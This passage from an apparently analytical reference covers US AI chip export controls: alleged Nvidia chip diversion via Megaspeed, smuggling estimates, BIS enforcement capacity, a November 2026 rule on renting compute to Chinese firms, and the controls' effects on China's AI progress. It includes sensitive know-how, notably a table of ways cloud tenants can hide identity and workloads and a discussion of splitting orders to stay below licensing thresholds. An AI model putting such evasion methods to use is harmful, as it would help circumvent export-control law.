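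McGuire also reports that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after the June 2025 block. One possible supplier was Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Companies can sell chips to Aivres inside the United States without a license. Nvidia's do-not-sell list covered only Nvidia's own sales, so other sellers were free to ignore it, whereas adding Megaspeed to the Entity List would have bound all of them.

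Commerce may have waited because listing a company warns it that investigators are watching. But the delay let more chips through. Representative Gregory Meeks has asked why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its concerns.

### What Nvidia's chief executive testified

Jensen Huang answered questions from House investigators on 1 December and from the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He told the senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips to China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said the smuggling happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer manufacturers, and that the final users were not Nvidia's customers.

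Explaining Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed, Huang said that Nvidia staff had visited the company's data centers in Malaysia and reported no evidence of diversion. Some equipment was still in boxes, and Nvidia's general counsel stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of them, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). Huang said he heard of the decision later and did not know when Nvidia told the Commerce Department. In Decoding Fox News's transcript, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking* (2026), he also said that the block was "not because of ownership" and that he recalled Megaspeed as a Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner.

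He had told the House less two days earlier. According to the House committee's Republican majority, he could not say then why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, how many chips it had sold, or what checks it had made on the company.

Hanson (2026) points out in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* that Huang's written statements also changed. On 1 December he wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. For the Senate he wrote only that he "did not believe" it was doing so. The later statement could still be true if investigators found that Megaspeed had smuggled chips.

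A seller's liability depends largely on what it knew. The quick certification and Megaspeed's small balance sheet are traditional red flags, but they do not prove that anyone at Nvidia recognized them as such. A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The department has subpoenaed Nvidia, but *DOJ serves Nvidia subpoenas related to alleged Chinese spy's data center company* (McGreevy, Gibson and Spunt, 2026) cites a source who said the company is not the target.

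### How many chips reach China

CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, but thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its researchers modeled the two versions of the smuggling route using a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random values for uncertain inputs, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. As a rough check, the marketplace listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considers that data patchy and probably unreliable.

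Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025 together is 466,000 chips. It made two separate calculations and blended the results, giving more weight to the one based on diversion:

- **Diversion.** Epoch AI added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 157,000 in all. It reduced the total to allow for false reports and failed shipments, then raised it to allow for smuggling that nobody noticed.
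- **Resale.** It multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers. It then added chips that buyers obtain without going through a dealer.

ChinaTalk's analyst Aqib Zakaria extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. The ranges in the table are 90 percent intervals, as Epoch AI reports them.

| Period | CNAS, extended by ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
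|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| 2025 | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| Both years | 378,000 (191,000 to 1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000 to 1,086,000) |

The similar totals support each other less than they appear to, because Epoch AI borrowed part of its resale model from CNAS and all three groups rely on much of the same journalism. Epoch AI's two calculations may also count some of the same chips.

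The most important unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. If investigators had good evidence of 100,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent, 400,000 at 25 percent and a million at 10 percent. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch AI based the 25 percent figure partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

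Proven cases give only a very low minimum for the amount of smuggling, because they exclude smuggling that was never detected. The 1,776 chips in the Hao Global plea are less than half a percent of Epoch AI's estimate. The total from alleged cases is much larger, but it is not a reliable minimum because some allegations may be wrong. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips make up nearly a third of that total, and Nvidia says it has since found substantially all of them. New reporting could also raise the total. The Information, citing two unnamed people, reported that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 chips into China. Grunewald says it is unclear how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases.

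Epoch AI converts its estimate of smuggled chips to H100 equivalents, because many of the chips were newer and faster than the H100, and gets 660,000. That would be roughly a third of China's AI compute, which the controls are meant to limit, and about 3 percent of the world's. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, but that description is close to accurate only relative to world supply.

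### The enforcers' resources

BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025, and the White House asked Congress for $313 million for the following fiscal year. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, compared with the $55 million that BIS had for export enforcement. Burnham gives a higher figure, $122 million, for federal spending on policing export controls in 2025, but may be counting more activities. Either annual enforcement figure is far less than the value of the servers in the Super Micro case.

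In 2025 BIS had roughly 150 special agents and about a dozen export control officers at US embassies and consulates. Only one of the officers covered Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS says it has since greatly increased its enforcement staff.

In fiscal 2025 BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, nearly all of them after the goods had shipped. Its dozen overseas officers did about 88 percent of the checks, or around 135 each. That is two or three a week, covering every kind of controlled product. An officer with that workload can confirm that a company exists and look at some equipment, but can hardly switch on hundreds of servers to see whether they are real.

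BIS reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, and 162 indictments, up from 112. But Cadence, which makes chip-design software, accounts for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties, and BIS's list of 65 convictions for fiscal 2025 includes cases involving firearms, aircraft parts and a drug conspiracy. The totals show that BIS has become tougher on exporters in general, but they are much weaker evidence of the risk that a chip smuggler faces.

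### When smuggling pays

A simple example shows what it would take to deter a smuggler. Suppose he buys $10 million worth of servers and sells them in China. Epoch AI puts resale prices there at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so he makes $5 million to $10 million before expenses. If the United States catches him, a court can take the proceeds and BIS can fine him twice the value of the transaction, or $20 million. Together with the $10 million he paid for the servers, he loses $30 million. If p is the chance that this happens, then

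expected profit = (1 − p) × resale margin − p × $30 million

| Chance of the full penalty | Expected profit if he resells at 1.5 times cost | Expected profit if he resells at 2 times cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3.25 million | $8 million |
| 10% | $1.5 million | $6 million |
| 25% | −$3.75 million | $0 |
| 50% | −$12.5 million | −$10 million |

Smuggling becomes unprofitable when the chance of paying the full penalty reaches about 14 percent at the lower resale price, or 25 percent at the higher one. Epoch AI's central estimate is that journalists or officials notice 25 percent of smuggled chips, but many of those cases never lead to a penalty. If the government collected the full penalty from two of every five smugglers detected, the chance of paying it would be 10 percent, and smuggling would be profitable at either price.

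Higher fines would not change this much for a shell company, which can send its money abroad and close. They are a stronger threat to established distributors. A distributor that earns 5 percent on the same $10 million sale makes $500,000 and risks a $20 million fine, so knowingly helping a smuggler loses money on average once the chance of a fine exceeds about 2.4 percent. BIS could probably deter more smuggling per investigation by targeting the companies that supply front companies, although it would have to show what those suppliers knew to prosecute them.

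The example leaves out prison, which threatens individuals in a way that fines cannot. It also treats each shipment separately. A smuggler with a 10 percent chance of being caught each time has a 52 percent chance of being caught at least once in seven shipments, and investigators can then trace the earlier ones. These risks should discourage people who live in the United States or travel there, but a broker who stays in China risks little more than losing a shipment.

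### Paying people to report smuggling

Warehouse workers, freight agents and sales staff often see evidence that BIS would need months to find. CNAS proposes paying them to report it, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does for securities fraud. The SEC gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their tips help it collect. It has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies that it collected between $7 billion and $22 billion in those cases.

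The reward for the $20 million fine in the example would be $2 million to $6 million. This is comparable to the smuggler's own profit, so an employee could earn more by reporting the scheme than by taking a share of it. A bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill to create such a program in April 2025. CNAS also suggests allowing *qui tam* lawsuits, in which a private person sues a violator on the government's behalf and keeps part of the penalty.

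Rewards would cost the government little, since they come out of money it would not otherwise have collected. But because they depend on that money, they would attract more reports about large American companies than about shell companies with empty accounts. BIS would also need staff to sort good tips from bad ones.

### Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

Abroad, American investigators depend on the local police, who enforce local law, and that law may not prohibit everything that the EAR does.

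In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that news reports linked to Nvidia chips. Prosecutors later put the value of the transactions at $390 million. One defendant, who has pleaded not guilty, appears to be the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI attributes $250 million worth of chips to Aperia and $140 million to a man named Li Ming, which add up to the prosecutors' figure.

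Fraud law lets Singapore act without enforcing another country's export controls, because lying to a supplier about where its servers will go is a crime in itself. But fraud requires a supplier who was deceived, so the law would be hard to apply to a case like Super Micro's, in which prosecutors say that insiders at the supplier organized the scheme.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export, transship or carry through the country any high-performance AI chip of American origin, and companies must notify the authorities 30 days in advance. This allows Malaysian customs officers to stop chips leaving for China under Malaysian law. However, officers still have to recognize the chips, and smugglers who label servers as generic computer parts are unlikely to apply for permits.

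Taiwan has jurisdiction closer to the source, since many servers with Nvidia chips are first shipped from there. *Secret supply chains* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that nine people faced charges in the port city of Keelung in August 2026 over the smuggling of B300s to China. It describes all nine as Nvidia employees, one of them a senior manager, but this needs confirmation because the article wrongly calls these the first charges against individuals for violating the controls.

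## Controlling rented computing power

A company can train a model on chips it does not own. It can send its code and data to a data center in another country, run the training over the internet and download the finished model. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips this way even if it could not legally buy them.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that the headquarters test has been in force since 17 November 2023. Under that test, Alibaba needed a license to buy H100s for its own data center in Malaysia, but no license was required if a Malaysian company bought the same chips and rented them to Alibaba.

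### Chinese tenants in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies made heavy use of rented computing power overseas. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centers (republished in The Irish Times as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, 2025). Its sources said that such training had grown steadily since April, when Washington restricted the H20. The companies leased capacity in data centers that non-Chinese firms owned and ran, according to Reuters' *China's tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips*. One Singapore operator told the *Financial Times* that the arrangement was "all legally compliant".

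*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes two other deals. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Under the assumptions of the training example at the start of this reference, Tencent's chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in under three months, while INF Tech's would need about a year and a half.

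### Goods, services and the Remote Access Security Act

The EAR governs goods, software and technology. A company that rents out a chip hands over none of these, because the chip stays in its rack and the customer receives only results. That fits BIS's 2009 opinion that such a rental is not an export. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS reasoned similarly that a foreigner could use software on an American server as long as he could not download it.

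The government had two ways around this. BIS could attach conditions to the export of the chips, a power that Tan says it had but did not use. Or Congress could change the law so that remote access itself counted as an export.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licenses for cloud services directly. Providers would have to verify their customers' identities or face civil and criminal penalties. The House passed a version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. By May 2026, the House had passed a revised version. The bill would not ban any rental by itself, since BIS would still have to write the rules.

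Its main advantage is that it would also cover data centers inside the United States, which export licensing does not reach. Tan warns that if the US government restricted only foreign data centers, Chinese companies might rent from American ones instead. He thinks some probably do so already, though there is little public information. Chinese companies seem to prefer data centers in other countries because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States.

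### The November 2026 rule, step by step

BIS chose to regulate the chips. Its new section of the EAR, § 744.24, requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, and computers containing them, under three conditions:

- the chips will be used in a data center that supplies computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau;
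- the amount supplied to such companies exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' individual TPPs;
- the party making the sale or transfer knows this.

Suppose a Taiwanese server maker sells 1,000 B200s to a Japanese data center operator that plans to rent them all to a Chinese game company. The chips total 40 million TPP, so the server maker needs a license if it knows of the plan. Being aware that the plan is highly probable counts as knowing, for instance if the operator's loan documents name the tenant. If the operator has no tenant yet and nothing else looks suspicious, the server maker can ship without a license under this section.

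The operator may need a license later. If it signs the Chinese tenant a year after delivery, the chips' end use changes, which counts as an in-country transfer even though the chips do not move. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to an operator that took no part in the original export. BIS can therefore in effect require a license for a rental agreement without treating the rental as an export.

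The EAR normally exempts foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but companies that know of the prohibited use cannot get this exemption by building the chips into a foreign product.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications for rentals case by case. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks videos for a social media user or products for a shopper. BIS argues that these systems do not pose the same security threat, but chips that rank videos can also train language models. The exemption matters a great deal to ByteDance, which created TikTok.

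Data centers already supplying such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, or until 17 February 2027, to get a license to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which presumably means trouble buying more chips. Because Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's capacity in contracts of five to seven years, some operators could lose a tenant long before they have paid for their hardware.

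BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments, as Johnson reported, but will accept them until 19 January 2027. Operators therefore have to prepare applications before they know whether BIS will change the threshold. BIS took an average of 62 days per application in 2025, and at that pace an operator would have to apply by about 17 December to expect an answer in time. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so operators may hesitate to describe their past business in an application.

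### The threshold in chips

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so about 758 of them reach the limit of 12,000,000 (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758). The table shows the same calculation for other chips and the number of eight-chip servers that would take an operator over the limit.

| Chip | TPP | Chips at the threshold | Eight-chip servers needed to exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | about 2,400 | 301 |
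| H100 | 15,832 | about 760 | 95 |
| B200 | 40,000 | 300 | 38 |
| B300 | about 56,000 | about 215 | 27 |

If INF Tech's chips were equivalent to B200s, they totaled about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold. Tencent's deal was 50 times the threshold.

A customer just under the limit, with about 750 H100s, could repeat DeepSeek's training run for V3 in five to six months. The 10²⁶-operation run would take about ten years. Customers below the threshold can therefore fine-tune models and train modest ones, but can't practically train the largest ones at a single site.

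TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A Chinese university that rented 1,000 H100s for one day would exceed it, while a company that rented 700 for a year would not, though the company could do about 250 times as much computation. A limit on total operations would match the concern about training more closely, but a seller could not calculate that total before shipping the chips.

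To stop operators from dividing a large cluster among several buildings, BIS also adds up the computing power in "linked data centers". These are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

### Hard cases

Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers. Each rental is below the threshold, but the company has 7,000 chips in total, or about 111 million TPP. If it connects them for a single training run, BIS could argue that the data centers are linked. But each provider would know only about its own 700 chips, so it would have no reason to apply for a license.

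Slow connections between sites hinder training much more than inference, because each site can run its own copies of a model for inference. Splitting an order is therefore a better way around the rule for a company that serves many users than for one training a frontier model. BIS could detect splitting by having providers report every large Chinese customer and then adding up the reports, which would require a reporting threshold well below 12 million TPP.

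**Several tenants in one data center.** Ten Chinese companies might each rent 100 H100s from the same operator. Together they exceed the threshold, but none does alone. In explaining the rule, BIS refers to computing power supplied to "an entity" in one passage and to "companies" in another, so the threshold could apply to each tenant or to all of them combined. A cautious operator would add the tenants together. BIS should clarify this after the comment period.

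The license requirement depends on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, which can be unclear when ownership is mixed. If a Chinese technology group owns 45 percent of a Singapore company, and a Japanese investor and a local fund own the rest, the Chinese group may or may not be a parent, depending on who controls the board. The suspended ownership rule for the Entity List is clearer because it applies at 50 percent ownership, as Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) explains.

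The operator has to investigate in any case, because BIS expects data centers to check for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) warns that European privacy law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may forbid companies from obtaining the ownership data they need for the Entity List rule. The same laws could also hinder data centers' checks.

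A Thai start-up with no Chinese owners could rent 2,000 H100s and resell the computing time to a customer in Shenzhen. The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so this should need a license, but whether anyone applies for one depends on what the start-up tells the operator. A Chinese start-up that really moves its headquarters to Singapore and has no Chinese parent appears to fall outside the rule, even if its engineers stay in Beijing.

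### What a provider can see

Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, although Tan notes that they technically can. They can learn a lot without reading any customer's data.

| What the provider can observe | What it suggests | How a tenant can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Company records and payments | Who the customer is and who owns it | Use a shell company or middleman |
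| Login addresses | Where the users are | Route traffic through another country |
| Number and type of chips rented | Whether the customer exceeds the threshold | Split the order among providers |
| Power use and traffic between chips | Whether many chips are working on one long job, as in training | Mix several jobs or add dummy work |
| Volume of data sent out | Whether a large model may have left the site | Send it in pieces, or run the model on site |

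The provider is most certain of how many chips a customer rents, because it bills for them. It is much less certain who the customer is, and the license requirement depends on that. If a customer leases whole servers and installs its own software, the provider may see little more than electricity use and network traffic.

The exemption for recommender systems also makes enforcement harder. Training a recommender can keep many chips busy for a long time, as training a language model does, so power and traffic readings may not distinguish the two. An operator could ask the tenant for a written declaration, but verifying it would require inspecting the software or using signed workload records, which are not yet ready for large clusters.

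Under the January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China, applicants must also verify that neither the recipient nor its cloud customers will transfer model weights trained on the chips to users unknown to BIS, according to Fenwick. A cloud provider can get this promise in writing, but it cannot see what a customer does with a model once the customer has downloaded it.

Tan suggests auditing customers only when their use passes a set amount of computing power, and reviewing licenses only for clusters large enough to train frontier models. This would spare providers from investigating thousands of small accounts. It would also give customers more reason to split orders to stay under the threshold, so providers would need to compare owners and payment details even for customers below it.

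### Objections and replies

Host governments have a lot of investment at stake. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion for data centers since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that data-center and cloud investments there reached 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026, and that projects that depend on Chinese demand are now at risk. Garekar's *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026) says the crackdown could end the region's data-center boom.

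These governments have nevertheless responded cautiously. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply. Singapore said it was discussing the details with US officials, and Indonesia asked its industry about the likely impact (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country did not want to become a transshipment hub and would examine data centers more closely. Their cooperation helps BIS, which has few staff in the region and cannot read a Malaysian company's customer records without help.

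Data center companies face higher costs and may lose customers. Tan argues that if vetting is expensive enough, foreign operators may switch to Chinese chips, which come without American conditions. This is mainly a long-term concern, as is Microsoft's similar warning about the AI Diffusion Rule.

Supporters reply that it makes little sense to ban the sale of a chip but allow its full use over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the rule as bringing remote access into line with controls on physical shipments. CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) calls for oversight of American clouds too, and warns that they could be supplying computing power that China lacks. Supporters also object to American hardware helping Chinese developers catch up with American ones.

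Renting has a security advantage over selling because a provider can cut off a customer in minutes, while nobody can recall a chip that has reached China. Tan adds that US intelligence agencies can legally collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, so rentals may reveal what Chinese developers are doing. This is a better argument for allowing rentals from American companies than from the Malaysian or Japanese ones, over which US agencies have less legal power. The public does not know how valuable such intelligence is.

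Tan also objects that Washington can use the threat of cloud controls only once, and may waste it by acting early. China could also retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting rare earth exports after BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries. Case-by-case licensing partly answers the first point, because BIS can tighten or relax its decisions as relations change. It does little about the risk of retaliation, and it makes the strength of the control depend on trade negotiations as well as on what operators report.

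## What the controls have achieved and what they have cost

The chip controls, now four years old, could succeed in three ways: by reducing China's compute, by delaying its AI models, or by delaying its military's access to useful AI. Reducing compute might not achieve the other two, because Chinese developers might do more with fewer chips, or the military might need very few. BIS justifies the controls mainly by the military danger, but there is much better evidence about their effect on compute than about their effect on the military.

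### China's share of AI compute

About 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies, and that their share had fallen over time.

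The lower estimate of 5 percent excludes smuggled chips, which explains much of the difference. It amounted to about a million H100 equivalents out of a world total of about 20 million. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents brings China's share to about 8 percent.

Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and nobody outside the cloud industry knows how many there are. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents. The high figure is an upper bound rather than a likely amount, but even the low figure would equal about 40 percent of the compute inside China. Before November 2026, the controls were therefore better at keeping chips out of China than at stopping Chinese companies from using them.

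China's largest projects are also much smaller than American ones. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site holds 81,000 H100 equivalents and has 170 megawatts of power for its computers. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, compared with roughly 1.3 kilowatts for an actual H100, including its share of the server and cooling. Huawei therefore uses over 60 percent more electricity for the same rated computing power.

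### How far Chinese models lag

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, has come from the United States. Through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar result in the spring of 2026, when it estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI 2026). Results on the tests DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the controls, but it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results and included some that developers cannot train on.

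The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on the test. V4 Pro scored 90 percent on a well-known set of science questions, compared with 96 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished programming test, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Top models already score near the maximum on older public tests, so these tests can make models look closer than they are. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index for 2026 found a gap of 2.7 percent between the top American and Chinese models. A small difference in score can represent several months of progress.

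In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, the strongest challenge so far to the idea of a steady lag. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. Moonshot's own results were more mixed. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) found that K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests Moonshot published and Fable 5 on 12. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute nevertheless wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

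That conclusion now looks premature. K3.1 Pro, a stronger version that Moonshot released in October, scored about 46 to 47 on a broad index, 11 to 12 points below the leading closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so four to eight months is a reasonable estimate of the Chinese lag for 2026 as a whole.

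### What Chinese laboratories say about chip shortages

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In November 2026, Tencent said its next model would be late and development would slow. Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly before returning to its earlier pace in 2028. An analyst at Counterpoint Research blamed the American controls for the delays in Chinese models, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

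Moonshot has reportedly said that the gap between its major releases would grow from six months to a year or more if it lost its overseas data centers. EconoTimes also reports that Z.ai, another Beijing developer, may postpone a model expected in November until 2027.

If a company releases a model every six months, its newest model is three months old on average. With yearly releases, the average is six months. So if Moonshot switched from six-monthly to yearly releases, and its new models were as close to the frontier on release day as before, its average lag would grow by about three months, for example from six months to nine. Nine months is also the upper figure in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

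These are forecasts, and the companies have reasons to blame chips when a product is late. A canceled contract is better evidence: Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center the week the November rule came out, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot may have other sources of chips. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the company agreed to rent 32 servers in China with banned B300 chips. Moonshot disputes the documents. At eight chips per server, the rental would provide the equivalent of about 900 H100s.

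### DeepSeek as a test case

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, the following month. R1 performed nearly as well as the best reasoning model OpenAI was then selling. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at under $6 million, and Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day as investors wondered whether AI still needed so many chips.

DeepSeek's V3 was trained on 2,048 H800s, which matched the H100's TPP but were not covered by the 2022 limits. The $6 million figure was an estimated rental price for a single training run and left out the hardware, salaries and earlier experiments. Opponents of the controls nonetheless concluded that clever programming had made them ineffective. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) credits DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data rather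 than access to the most advanced chips.

Supporters therefore treated V3 as an argument for tighter limits. Their account of which chips DeepSeek used is the better one, but tighter limits would probably not have prevented V3. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about one-sixth as many as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. A country with hundreds of thousands of AI chips can always find 2,000 for one project. The controls can only limit how many such projects it runs at once and how large the biggest one is.

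DeepSeek's later models fit this view. The company tried to train a successor, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. In December 2025 DeepSeek released V3.2, which scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro already had 154.0, and OpenAI's o3, released about eight months earlier, in April, had scored 146.8. In its technical report, DeepSeek attributed V3.2's narrower general knowledge partly to having less compute for training. V4 Pro was also about eight months behind.

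DeepSeek has stayed close to the frontier without reaching it, and CAISI found that its V4 Pro model cost less to use than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven tests. The controls have clearly not stopped China from producing good, inexpensive models. If the controls were meant to keep Chinese models from matching the best American ones, DeepSeek's record is consistent with success, though it does not prove that they were the cause.

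### Military use

No public evidence shows that the controls have delayed a Chinese weapon or intelligence system. A delay would be hard to see from outside, because the Chinese military does not publish its schedules and many of its uses of AI need little compute. The Chinese universities and institutes that C4ADS found buying small numbers of restricted chips may already have enough for those uses.

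Cyberattacks are a better place to look for an effect because they depend more on large general-purpose models. The British and American AI testing institutes evaluated Kimi K3 together soon after its release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest leading models at cyber tasks, even though it had nearly matched them on general tests. A shortage of compute could explain the gap, but so could Moonshot's choice of training data. The institutes also tested a commercial product, which a military could train further or replace with another model.

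### Nvidia's lost sales

Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China, including Hong Kong, in its fiscal year 2025, or 13 percent of its revenue. When the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. It also expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter.

By 2026, Jensen Huang was describing Nvidia's share of the Chinese market as zero, according to *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Nvidia later earned some revenue from H200 deliveries before stopping them.

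Beijing caused part of the loss. Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 again in August 2025, but Beijing restricted imports of the chip, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market*. The Institute for Security and Technology cites reports that Beijing also made some approvals for foreign chips conditional on buying domestic ones, in a ratio described as "70:30", and warned companies not to buy foreign chips unless necessary.

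The figures also overstate what lost sales in China cost Nvidia, as long as other customers want more chips than it can make. Memory is scarce, and a memory stack that does not go into a chip for Alibaba can go into one for Microsoft. The H20 was an exception because Nvidia had designed it for China and few others wanted it. The greater long-term harm to Nvidia is that Chinese programmers learn to work with its competitors' chips.

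### Huawei's output and its memory shortage

Huawei has taken most of the business that Nvidia lost. It expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* estimates even faster growth, from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The two sets of figures probably cover different things, because $4.73 billion a quarter would be nearly $19 billion a year, more than Huawei expects for 2026.

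*The Great Decoupling* (Park, 2026) reports that the investment firm Bernstein projects Huawei will have about half of the Chinese market and Nvidia about 8 percent. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to meet 86 percent of domestic demand by 2030.

Huawei's share of the Chinese market is a poor measure of how much compute it can supply. Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Its latest chips are also much weaker than Nvidia's. The Ascend 950DT does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, although its memory bandwidth is similar. Huawei's total for the year comes to about 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

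High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main bottleneck. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2026 divides Huawei's chips by the memory they use:

| Chip | Memory | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from stockpiles and smuggling | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

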